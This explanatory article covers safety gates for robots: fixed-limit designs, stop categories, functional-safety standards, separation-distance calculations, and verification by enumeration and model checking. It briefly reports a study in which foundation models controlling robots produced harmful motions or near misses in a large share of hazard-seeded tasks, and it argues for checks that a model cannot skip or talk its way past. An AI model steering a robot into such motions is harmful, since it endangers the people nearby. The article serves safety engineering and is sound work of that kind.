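# Fixed-limit safety gates in robot control, and whether learned components can do their job

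## What a safety gate is and where it sits in a robot

A safety gate is a component between the part of a robot that proposes motions and the motors that carry them out. It can block a proposed motion, limit it, or replace it with a different one. Factory robot arms have long had simple gates. Engineers set a maximum speed, a maximum force and a region the arm must stay inside, and the arm stops when a reading exceeds one of these limits. Robots now increasingly get their motions from neural networks, and engineers disagree about whether the gate for such a robot should be a short list of fixed rules, a calculation that runs while the robot moves, or a second neural network.

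The task controller proposes the robot's motions. It may be an ordinary program, a learned policy (a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into movements) or a large general-purpose model. Often it is several of these stacked together, and for safety purposes the whole stack counts as one task controller. For example, Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a Google model that talks with people and plans a task in steps, then hands the movement to a lower-level vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions.

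### One command on its way to the motor

When a robot arm puts a cup on a shelf, its task controller sends each joint a new target many times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's humanoid robot, in which one network issues joint targets 200 times a second and another turns them into actuator commands 1,000 times a second. Without a gate, each command goes straight to the motor drive, the electronics that feed current to the motor. A gate belongs after the last layer of the task controller, because anything that comes after the gate could override it.

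The command reaches the gate together with sensor readings, such as the joint's position and speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the incoming command the "desired" input and the outgoing command the "actual" input. The gate's first priority is to keep the machine within its safety limits. Subject to that, it should keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one. When nothing is wrong, the two are identical.

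Now suppose the elbow has a speed limit of 1 radian per second (about 57 degrees) and the task controller asks for 1.4.

The gate can block a command, which prevents the motion from starting or stops it if it is under way. The gate in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blocks whole actions instead of split-second motor commands. After a rejection, the planning model has to use new camera images to propose a different action.

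The gate can limit the command and pass on 1.0. For a joint that may turn either way, the rule fits on one line:

actual = max(−1, min(1, desired))

Hobbs and colleagues call this a hard clamp. It takes little computation and is easy to check, but it changes the motion. If the gate slows the elbow but not the shoulder, the hand no longer follows the path the task controller planned.

The gate can also replace the command with one from a simpler backup controller. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a common design, the Simplex filter, which predicts the machine's state one time step ahead under the desired input. If that state is safe, the filter passes the desired input through unchanged; otherwise it sends the backup input. A state is safe only if the machine can still avoid breaking a rule later. Hobbs and colleagues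 give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no rule yet but cannot brake in time. Once the machine has recovered, the decision module can hand control back, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes.

A real case of replacement comes from aviation, where the task controller was a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in his F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and his instructor shouted over the radio, but both relied on the unconscious pilot to act. The gate, an automatic system that needed no action from him, then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

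A safety gate is useful when the task controller is too complicated to check. The gate uses only the machine's state and the proposed command, so checking the gate gets no harder as the task controller grows, and engineers need not repeat the check each time they change the task controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a gate raises confidence in the system but that engineers still need some confidence in the task controller.

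### Deterministic, enumerable, verified

Arguments about gates lean on three words that are easy to run together.

A gate is deterministic if it gives the same output, within a known time, whenever its inputs and its internal state are the same. It is enumerable if its states, input classes and responses form a finite list that people can write out and check in full. An input class is a range of readings that the gate treats alike, such as "any speed over the limit". A toy gate with two states (running and stopped) and three input classes (all readings within limits, a reading over its limit, a sensor fault) has six cases, which a person can check in a few minutes.

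Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from validation, which checks whether the system meets its users' needs. A verified gate has been shown to meet its written requirements, but it can still be unsafe if those requirements are wrong or incomplete.

A frozen neural network, one whose weights no longer change, can be deterministic even though nobody can list its output for every possible input. It is deterministic if the software draws no random numbers and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order and on time. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) uses a very small network, with two layers of 32 units each, to choose a robot's final action. In the paper's indoor task, this network takes in eleven laser distances and a short vector from a larger model. Even if each distance is rounded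 to one of 100 values, the lasers alone give 10²² combinations. A computer checking a billion combinations per second would need more than 300,000 years to check them all.

A small deterministic network can still be verified even if it has too many possible inputs to enumerate. Given a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, a solver searches the region for an input that produces a forbidden output. If it proves that there is none, the result covers every input in the region without anyone listing them. As Corsi and colleagues explain, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that every known method becomes impractically slow in the worst cases, and current solvers can handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data).

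A gate can also be enumerable but wrong, for example if an engineer typed a limit of 10 where the specification called for 1. A reader will probably spot that mistake because the list is short, but the list won't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. Zhu and colleagues point out that an arm can follow a collision-free path and still set an electronic device down in water. A gate that checks only for collisions passes that motion, which makes it a missed hazard (a dangerous motion that the gate lets through).

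### Stopping, and the safe state

For most robots the gate's last resort is to stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for that company's arms:

| Category | What happens | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off |
| 1 | The robot slows under control, then power goes off | Off |
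| 2 | The robot slows under control | On |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path until it stands still. An axis can also keep moving after the power is cut, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep people out of the zone of operation while it coasts down. The advantage of category 0 is that it depends only on the power going off and the brakes holding. Categories 1 and 2 need the drives to keep working while the robot slows, and after a category 2 stop the motors still have the power to move.

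The safe state is the condition the gate puts the robot in when it intervenes. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* defines it as a category 0 or category 1 stop, which removes drive power, so a category 2 stop does not qualify. According to Texas Instruments (2022), industrial robots are required to stay in the safe state after a fault until someone has corrected the fault.

This definition makes sense for an arm bolted to the floor. The F-16 had no such state, so its gate was designed to level the wings and climb instead. A two-legged robot that loses motor power may fall on someone nearby. Even when stopping harms nobody, it delays work, and a gate that produces many false stops (interventions when there was no danger) gives its owners a reason to switch it off.

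### How dependable the gate has to be

A gate can also fail, and industry standards grade how often it may do so. Machine builders use the performance levels (PL) in ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e. The more general IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level applies to a single safety function, such as "limit the elbow's speed", not to the whole robot. For functions in frequent or constant use, which include most of a robot gate's functions, both scales are based on the number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when the robot needs it.

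| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| PL d, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

An earlier edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1, accepted either PL d or SIL 2. In both cases, according to Texas Instruments, it required an architecture in which no single fault could disable the safety function, and designers typically meet this requirement with two separate channels. Universal Robots rates each safety function of its arms at PL d, with fewer than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in 630 years of continuous operation. If a function also depends on an external device, that device's failure rate is added to this figure.

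These numbers seem very large for one robot, but less so for a fleet. If 10,000 arms ran day and night at exactly that rate, a given safety function would fail dangerously on one of them about every 23 days. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because harm also requires a hazard to occur before anyone notices the fault. Showing by testing alone that a component is this dependable would take a very large number of hours, which matters a lot for learned gates.

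The failure rates describe random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks or a chip that dies. Design errors, which engineers call systematic faults, are present from the first day and show up whenever the right conditions occur. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Functional Safety* that reliability calculations cannot always include them. The standards address them through rules on how people specify, design, program, test and document the function, and on what competence they need. These rules get stricter as the SIL rises, so a SIL 3 label covers both the failure rate and the development process.

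This division goes back to an older dispute. Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that software belonged in a safety function. According to Lundteigen, they objected that software was less transparent, its faults could stay hidden for years, people could change it too easily, and the methods for developing it were immature. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, allowed software in safety functions and set rules for how it was developed. Most of the engineers' objections also apply to neural networks today. A network that has learned the wrong response because of a gap in its training data has a systematic fault. Redundancy, the usual remedy for hardware faults, does not help, because two copies of the network on two channels will make the same mistake at the same time.

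### Motions that nobody wrote down

When people programmed robots line by line, they wrote each line for a reason, and an engineer could in principle read the program and work out which motions it might command, however tedious that was. This is getting harder as learned networks replace hand-written code. In Helix 02, Figure replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with a network of ten million parameters, trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data.

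The new controllers are also meant to work in places their makers have never seen. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that, according to Figure, robots running a later version completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's human-behaviour data. A robot that can make a bed in an unfamiliar house is producing motions that nobody could have listed beforehand.

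Some of those motions will be dangerous. Zhu and colleagues had six leading foundation models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control robots in 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical arm. The share of runs that ended in harm, or in a near miss such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The researchers deliberately put a hazard into the tasks, so these are not accident rates for ordinary housework. But the results show that a model capable of controlling a robot through a task cannot yet serve as its own safety gate.

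Engineers have proposed four kinds of protection. The first is a fixed-limit gate, which uses only fixed rules. Engineers set its limits and responses before use and don't change them during operation. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly favours deterministic checks that the model "can neither skip nor persuade". The second is a computed gate, which uses a model of the robot to work out at each step which motions are safe. It often does this with a control barrier function, a mathematical tool that *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast and minimally invasive. The third is a learned gate, which leaves the decision to a component trained on data. That component may be as small as the network that Corsi and colleagues verify or as large as a model that scores each action from camera images. The fourth puts learned judgement in front of a fixed gate. Kim, Chen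 and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar design in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. In their design, one layer rejects unwise plans and another enforces physical limits on every command, with margins that may shift with the assessed risk.

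## The case for fixed rules: how a fixed-limit gate is built

Functional-safety engineers, who design the protective parts of machines, conclude that a safety gate must be simple enough for people to understand completely, because it can overrule every other part of the robot and none of them can overrule it. The gate may stop a mistake in the task controller from reaching the motors, but a mistake in the gate itself reaches them unchecked.

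Engineers who build fixed-limit gates will give up some performance for a rule that people can understand. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors the floor around a robot arm. The arm runs at full speed while the outer field is clear. Its speed falls linearly as a person comes closer, and it stops once the person enters the inner field. More elaborate speed curves exist, but the linear one worked well enough in these cells, and a safety assessor can understand it during acceptance testing without having to rely on the designer's assurance.

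A small gate for one arm shows how the parts fit together. It has four states:

| State | What the arm may do |
|---|---|
| Run | Move at up to 1.0 m/s |
| Reduced speed | Move at up to 0.25 m/s |
| Controlled stop | Brake along its path, then stand still with the motors powered |
| Power off | Nothing; mechanical brakes hold the joints |

The gate has five yes-or-no inputs: whether someone has pressed the emergency stop, whether a person is too near, whether the arm's speed is above the limit, whether the latest command is stale, and whether the gate's two channels disagree. The inputs can combine in 32 ways, so the gate's four states give 128 cases, few enough for people to read every one.

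### Checking the command

The gate first checks that a command is valid data. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to running trained policies on physical robots, requires a command to have the right shape and data type, and every value in it to be finite. The check for finite values matters because a network whose arithmetic breaks down can output "not a number", a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is greater than a limit comes out false, so a gate that stops the arm only when the test comes out true would let the command through.

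Next the gate clamps each joint's target to that joint's allowed range and limits how far the target can move between commands. If the task controller sends 200 commands a second and the elbow may turn at up to 1 radian per second, the elbow's target may move at most 0.005 radians (about 0.3 degrees) per command.

The gate also checks the command's age with a watchdog timer. Each fresh command restarts a countdown, and if the countdown reaches zero, the gate treats the last command as stale. With a countdown of 50 milliseconds, the task controller can miss about ten commands before the gate reacts, and in that time an arm at full speed travels 5 centimetres. A crashed program may keep sending its last message, so each command should carry a counter value, and only a new value should restart the countdown.

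The example gate discards malformed commands without restarting the countdown. A single bad command delays the arm by a few milliseconds and a steady stream of them stops it, so the gate does not need a sixth input.

UniLabSim recommends testing these checks before connecting the policy to the motors. An engineer sends a command containing a "not a number" value and confirms that the safety layer rejects it, then sends a target outside the joint's range and confirms that the layer clamps it. Finally, the engineer cuts off the commands mid-run and confirms that the robot goes to its safe state.

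### Limits on what the arm does

Clamping limits the commands the task controller sends. The gate also needs limits on the arm's measured behavior, which cover the position and speed of each joint, the force at the hand, and the workspace (the region the arm must stay inside). A correct command can still produce a wrong motion if a motor drive fails or an engineer has entered the wrong weight for the load. Because the gate has already clamped the command, a measured speed above the limit means that something between the gate and the joint has probably broken, which is a good reason for a stronger response than another clamp.

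A limit often has to be stricter than the boundary it protects, because the robot takes time to stop. Suppose the hand must never cross a line 2.0 metres from the base. If the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, it travels 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres after it reaches the limit. The engineer therefore has to set the limit at 1.7 metres.

*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) warns that no single speed is safe for every machine and refers designers to the standards for each machine type. Force limits apply once the robot is touching someone. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the current robot standard sets pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges, and force limits, which matter most for broad or padded surfaces. The standard also distinguishes between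 trapping a person's hand and pushing their arm aside.

To stay small, the example gate leaves out measured position and force. Each would add one more yes-or-no input and one more rule.

### Safety functions in the motor drive

Many motor drives come with the gate's responses built in. IEC 61800-5-2, the safety standard for variable-speed drives, defines these functions, and Werner and colleagues list 17 of them. The ones that matter most for a robot gate are these:

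| Function | What the drive does |
|---|---|
| Safe torque off (STO) | Withholds the power that turns the motor |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Brakes the motor, then applies safe torque off |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | Brakes the motor, then holds it still under power |
| Safely limited speed (SLS) | Stops the motor if it exceeds a set speed |
| Safely limited position (SLP) | Stops the motor if it reaches a set position |

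Safe torque off is the simplest of these functions, and it is an example of a part that engineers can understand completely. The motor turns only if the drive creates a rotating magnetic field in it, which the drive does by switching six transistors on and off in a complicated pattern. The switching signals reach the transistors through optocouplers, small components that pass a signal as light so that no wire connects the processor to the high-voltage side. To remove the torque, a circuit cuts power to the optocouplers, so the processor's signals no longer reach the transistors even if it keeps producing them.

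Werner and colleagues examined how this can fail and ruled out that interference or a broken part could produce the right switching rhythm by accident. If certain pairs of faults occur in the power circuit at once, the motor can jerk by up to 180 degrees per pair of magnetic poles, but it cannot start running. The designer then has to check whether that jerk could hurt anyone. Safe torque off also does not brake the motor, so an arm that has to hold itself up against gravity needs mechanical brakes.

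Safe stop 1 and safe stop 2 are harder to get right because the drive has to actively brake the motor. In the simplest version, the drive starts braking and a timer triggers the next step after a fixed delay. Nothing checks the braking during the delay, so a faulty drive could keep the motor running or even speed it up. Werner and colleagues give the example of a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and can break loose if the load is unbalanced. For such a machine, they insist on the version that compares the actual speed with a planned braking curve and removes the torque as soon as the speed deviates from it.

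The example gate uses this monitored version for its controlled stop. During the stop, the speed limit falls to zero along a fixed braking curve, so if the drive fails to brake, the "speed above limit" input turns to yes.

### Two channels that must agree

To monitor a speed, a position or a braking curve, the drive needs processors, sensors and software, any of which can fail. In the two-channel layout that Werner and colleagues describe, two sensors measure the motor and two processors each calculate its speed. The processors compare their data, and each can shut off the motor independently, so if one breaks, the other can still stop the arm. A conventional drive that removes torque through a single channel can reach PL b at most, which is too low for most machine applications.

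The second channel can run inside a processor that the robot needs anyway. Texas Instruments describes designs with two external safety controllers, with one channel inside such a processor, and with both channels inside such processors.

Two channels never agree at every instant. For example, one of the two contacts in an emergency stop button always opens slightly before the other. The manual for one of ABB's safety controllers (ABB, 2020) describes a standard software block that turns two matching inputs into a single output and monitors how long they differ. The "channels disagree" input in the example works the same way and turns to yes only after the channels have differed for a set time.

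A second channel makes dangerous failures much rarer but adds false stops. If each channel independently fails to react one time in 1,000, both fail together one time in a million. But if each channel also raises a false alarm once a year, the arm stops unnecessarily twice a year, because either channel alone can stop it. Supporters of fixed gates think this tradeoff is worthwhile.

A fault in one channel can also go unnoticed for months because the other channel still works, leaving the gate without a backup. Drives therefore have to test their shut-off paths. Where a test would interrupt the machine and no better solution exists, IEC 61800-5-2 allows one test a year for PL d and requires one every three months or every day for PL e, depending on the design. Werner and colleagues add that the machine should automatically require the test and not run until the test has passed, so that testing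 doesn't depend on an operator remembering.

### The response rules and the reset

Several inputs can turn to yes at once, so the gate needs an order of priority. It goes down this list and takes the first line that applies:

| Priority | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has pressed the emergency stop | Power off |
| 2 | The channels disagree | Power off |
| 3 | The speed is above the limit | Power off |
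| 4 | A person is too near | Controlled stop |
| 5 | The command is stale | Controlled stop |
| 6 | None of these | Stay in the present state |

Whichever rule on the list applies, the gate never moves to a less restrictive state without a reset. For example, if the power is already off and a person walks up, the power stays off.

The emergency stop comes first because it has to override all other commands, as ABB notes in its manual. Lines 2 and 3 cut the power because a controlled stop depends on the drives and the speed measurement, and in these two cases one of them may have failed. When a person comes too near or commands stop arriving, there is no sign that the drives have failed, so the gate can let them brake the arm along its planned path. This is gentler on the load and leaves the arm in a position that matches the task controller's plan.

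After a stop, a person has to reset the gate, and the reset works only if all five answers are no. The first press takes the gate from power off or controlled stop to reduced speed, and a second press takes it to run. Because the arm always enters reduced speed from a standstill, it cannot already be exceeding the lower speed limit when that limit takes effect.

A well-known weakness of the reset button is that someone tired of pressing it can tape it down. The safety blocks in CODESYS, software for programming industrial controllers, therefore reset only when the signal changes from false to true. A button that stays down has no further effect, and some blocks report it as an error.

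### How near is too near

Four of the five inputs are fairly easy to define. "A person is too near" needs a distance, and the formula for it comes from a method called speed and separation monitoring, which ISO/TS 15066 set out for robots that share space with people. The idea is that the robot must have stopped before a person walking straight towards it can reach it:

distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins

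The first term is how far the person walks before the robot arm stops. The second is how far the robot arm travels before it starts to brake. The margins cover sensor errors and the possibility that a person's hand or arm enters the zone before the scanner detects it.

For the example, take a human speed of 1.6 m/s, which is the walking speed Bajrami and colleagues use from ISO 13855, the general standard on safety distances. The robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres. If the arm slows evenly, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so its braking distance is 1.0 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 metres. The formula then gives:

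1.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

The reaction time appears twice, because both the person and the arm keep moving until the braking starts. Each extra tenth of a second therefore adds 0.26 metres:

| Reaction time | Distance at which the arm must stop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.30 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.56 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.82 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.34 m |

If the zone is a circle around the arm, taking 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 to detect a person more than triples the floor area that people have to stay out of. A slow detection method therefore needs a larger zone even if it never misses anyone.

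The result also depends on how fast people move, which no gate can control. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in the half second the example arm needs to stop, and would reach it before it stopped. According to Drives and Controls, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also uses an approach speed of 2 m/s, which would raise the example's distance to 1.5 metres.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the same formula to a real arm, the Universal Robots UR5, with values chosen for a small workspace. The calculation uses a human speed of 0.8 m/s, a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a controller reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. With margins of 0.12 metres and constant deceleration, the distance comes to about 0.35 metres. Doubling the human speed to 1.6 m/s increases it by about half, to 0.53 metres.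 Engineers have to defend their choice of human speed in the risk assessment, because it is a judgement about how people will move.

### Restricted languages and ready-made blocks

A program that applies these rules and numbers can go wrong in many ways if it is written in a general-purpose language. It might enter a loop that never ends, for example. Safety engineers therefore restrict the features a programmer can use. The *Safety Software Technical Specification* (2023) from PLCopen, an industry association for controller software, limits the programming languages, data types and functions allowed in a safety program. If a program only runs through a fixed chain of simple steps, engineers can work out in advance the longest time a pass will take, which is half of what makes a gate deterministic.

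The specification also defines ready-made blocks for common jobs, such as reading an emergency stop button, comparing two inputs or handling a reset. It describes each block's inputs and outputs, the errors it detects and how it behaves after an error. All the blocks are based on a common state diagram. An engineer who builds the example gate from these blocks mostly connects parts that others have already tested.

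A programmer can still connect tested blocks incorrectly. ABB warns that its block for comparing two inputs should not be used alone, because it has no restart interlock (the function that keeps a machine stopped until someone resets it). A programmer who missed the warning could build a gate that lets the arm restart by itself.

*Safety-related application software for machinery* (Huelke, Becker and Eggeling, 2024) describes a method for catching such mistakes. Engineers write the program's specification as a cause-and-effect matrix, then check the finished program against it. The matrix lists causes, such as an open guard door, along one side and effects on the motors along the other, and a mark shows which cause leads to which effect. The table of response rules above is similar but simpler. The method follows the V-model, a development process that the standards require and that pairs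 each stage of design with a matching stage of testing.

Simple programs still take work. Huelke and colleagues developed their method because machine builders found the standards' software rules too general and often did not know how to apply them. PLCopen's specification is 194 pages long, though much of it describes blocks whose basic purpose can be stated in one sentence. Most of the effort goes into handling faults, such as a stuck contact.

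### Real arms and the 2025 standard

Commercial robot arms have such gates. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, from the UR5e arm's manual, lists one function that sets upper and lower limits for each joint's position and another that sets each joint's maximum speed. The owner chooses the settings after a risk assessment. If the arm exceeds a safety limit, it makes a category 0 stop, as in line 3 of the example.

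Cutting a wire in the emergency stop circuit also stops the arm. This type of circuit carries a signal all the time, and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire interrupts the signal too, so the fault triggers a stop instead of silently disabling the button.

The manual also states that the safety system does not monitor the end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) or its cable. If the gripper is holding a knife, the limits still apply to the arm, but the gate has no information about the knife.

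The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The part for robot makers, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has clauses on speed monitoring, software limits on motion, monitored standstill, and restart interlock and reset, so most of the example gate has a counterpart there. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that a binding annex lists the safety functions in a table, with the event that triggers each one and the intended result, much like the list of response rules in the example.

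Two of the new functions limit the time and distance a robot needs to stop, both of which the separation formula uses. For a robot without these functions, Hartmann and colleagues explain, the standard requires measurements of stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. The maker must also state each safety function's response time in the manual. Under the new rules for settings, checksums help to show whether anyone has altered a limit.

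How reliable a safety function must be now depends on the robot's class. Class I covers robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. Their safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. All other robots are in Class II, and their safety functions need PL d or SIL 2. The example arm moves at 1.0 m/s, so it is in Class II.

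The second part of the standard, for companies that install robots, gives a default level for each function. IBF Solutions lists a speed limit of at most 250 millimetres per second as mandatory, at PL d. It also lists PL d for a protective stop, which a sensor such as a laser scanner can trigger, but only PL c for an emergency stop. The emergency stop comes first in the order of priority, but its required level may be lower because it works only if someone presses it, so the design should not rely on it as the main protection. Designers may depart from the defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

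The new edition is less strict about having two channels. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, Markus Winter says that two channels are no longer mandatory if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough, and he asks whether single-channel safety will now come to robotics. This is a real question for supporters of fixed gates, because a single very reliable channel has fewer parts to understand but no second channel to check it against.

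### What the simplicity costs

People who favour fixed gates admit that their robots work more slowly and stop more often than they need to. In the example, the threshold of 1.3 metres assumes the arm is moving at full speed. At 0.25 m/s and with the same brakes, the arm could safely let people come as close as 0.56 metres, but the gate still stops it at 1.3 metres. The gate also stops the arm for someone who is only walking past, and then waits for a reset. If this happens 40 times in an eight-hour shift and each stop lasts 20 seconds, the arm loses about 13 minutes.

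Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard separation monitoring treats a person's speed as constant, which makes the predicted distances inaccurate and leads to needless halts.

A zone can slow the work by being too large or too small. Bajrami and colleagues explain that a large zone lets the arm move fast, but passers-by keep stepping into it and interrupting the work. A small zone has fewer interruptions, but the arm must move more slowly or brake harder, and a heavy arm can brake only as hard as its gears and load allow. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is first set up.

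The researchers recorded where people walked over several shifts and replayed those paths against a set of possible zones. For each zone, they added up the time lost to stops and to running below full speed. In one cell, the recommended safety distance was 1.44 metres instead of 1.74, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average over the test period. The gate stayed fixed. The camera software only made recommendations, which a safety engineer reviewed, so a software error could lead to a poor suggestion but could not disable the protection. The companies would not have allowed the cameras in without this arrangement.

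A zone that changes while the arm moves can save more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite work by Scalera and colleagues in which such a zone cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed one. The comparison suggests that a fixed zone can waste a lot of time, but it assumed the system already knew exactly where the person was, which is much harder to determine on a factory floor.

In a survey of German system integrators, which Bajrami and colleagues also cite, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. But few want to change a cell that has already passed its assessment, because any change requires a new assessment. Only 32% thought it was worth using data to reassess a cell already in operation, and Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company willing to try their method.

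## How a fixed-limit gate is enumerated and proved correct

The example gate's four states and 32 input combinations make a table of 128 rows. Each row gives the present state, the five answers and the next state. Here are seven of them:

| Present state | Emergency stop pressed | Channels disagree | Speed above limit | Person too near | Command stale | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | no | no | no | no | no | Run |
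| Run | no | no | no | yes | no | Controlled stop |
| Run | no | no | yes | yes | no | Power off |
| Reduced speed | no | no | no | no | yes | Controlled stop |
| Controlled stop | yes | no | no | no | no | Power off |
| Power off | no | no | no | yes | no | Power off |
| Power off | no | no | no | no | no | Power off |

Pressing the emergency stop button should always stop the robot. The button is pressed in 16 of the 32 input combinations. Across the four states, that makes 64 rows, and all of them end in power off.

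The gate should also have no path from power off to run without a reset. Such a path could be any length, so nobody can list them all, but checking 32 rows is enough. Every row that starts in power off also ends there, so the gate stays in power off no matter how many steps it takes.

The reset button is a sixth input and doubles the table to 256 rows. Pressing it changes the outcome in only three rows, none of which leads directly from power off to run.

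Reading the table can also reveal behavior that nobody thought to check. Of the original 128 rows, 116 end in power off, ten in controlled stop, one in reduced speed and one in run. The row that ends in reduced speed also starts there, so this gate never slows a running arm down. When a person comes too near, the arm goes straight from full speed to a stop. This follows from the response rules but is easy to miss when reading them. A designer who wanted the arm to slow down first would find the mistake in the table.

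### From measurements to yes or no

A speed sensor can report thousands of values, but the gate's threshold sorts them into two input classes, so the same table rows cover 1.001 m/s and 5 m/s.

The mistakes that tests miss tend to be at the boundary. If a programmer types 1.1 instead of 1.0, or writes "at least" where the specification has "more than", tests at 0.5 and 1.5 m/s will still pass. If the sensor reports speed in steps of 0.001 m/s, the engineer should test 0.999, 1.000 and 1.001 m/s in the run state, and 0.249, 0.250 and 0.251 m/s in reduced speed, where the limit is 0.25 m/s.

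*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor built this way for a robot that shares its workspace with a person. The monitor uses two distances, a maximum speed and a maximum force to sort the readings into four risk levels. Each level has one response: continue, slow down, protective stop or emergency stop. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The proofs show that, for all possible readings, the robot continues unhindered only at the lowest risk level and the emergency level always produces an emergency stop.

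The proofs hold for every choice of thresholds, even an absurd force limit of a million newtons. Rashid leaves the choice to whoever sets up the monitor. The monitor has so far run on seven invented situations, not on a physical robot. In one, the robot exceeds its speed limit and the monitor slows it down, whereas the example gate would cut the power. Either response is compatible with a proof, because the response policy is one of the proof's assumptions.

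Thresholds work when someone can state in advance which readings to group together, which is much harder for a camera. Even a 64 × 64 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴, possible values, and no threshold on the pixels separates the images that contain a person from the rest.

### Timers and memory

The 128-row table lists "the command is stale" as an input, but the gate works this out with a countdown, which is part of its memory. If the gate runs once per millisecond, a 50-millisecond countdown can have any of 51 values. A second timer, which lets the two channels differ for up to 20 milliseconds, has 21 values. The gate now has 4 × 51 × 21 = 4,284 states, and with 32 input combinations the table grows to 137,088 rows. To reset only on a fresh press, the gate must also store whether the button was already down, which at least doubles the number of rows.

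A computer can still go through all of these rows, but there are too many for a person to read. Engineers can keep the table readable by checking each timer separately, to confirm that its output turns to yes exactly when it should, and then treating that output as one of the five inputs.

### Model checking

A model checker is a program that searches a system's reachable states for one that violates a stated property. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps or set of input values that leads to the violation. For the example gate, this search amounts to reading the table. For larger programs, the checker translates the program and the property into logical formulas, and a solver can rule out very large groups of cases at once.

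CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used this method on the industrial controllers that keep people away from an accelerator's beam. In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022) report that the controllers for the accelerator's 16 access zones all run the same program with different settings. One function works out whether the doors and emergency handles in a group are all in a safe position. Its inputs and settings can combine in about 5.0 × 10⁵⁵⁵ ways. CERN's tool, PLCverif, checked the requirement for all 16 groups in 41 seconds and found no violation.

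Checking a second function produced counterexamples. One led the team to a formula in the specification that was missing a variable. Another exposed a bug in the conditions for releasing an access key, which the team fixed before the system went into service. Some other functions had so many inputs and settings that the number of states became a problem for the checker.

So this function, like a small neural network, can be proved to meet its requirement although it has far too many inputs to enumerate. The proof was helped by the requirement being a formula about doors and handles. Nobody has such a formula for "this image contains a person", so even a solver that could process 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ images would have nothing to check them against.

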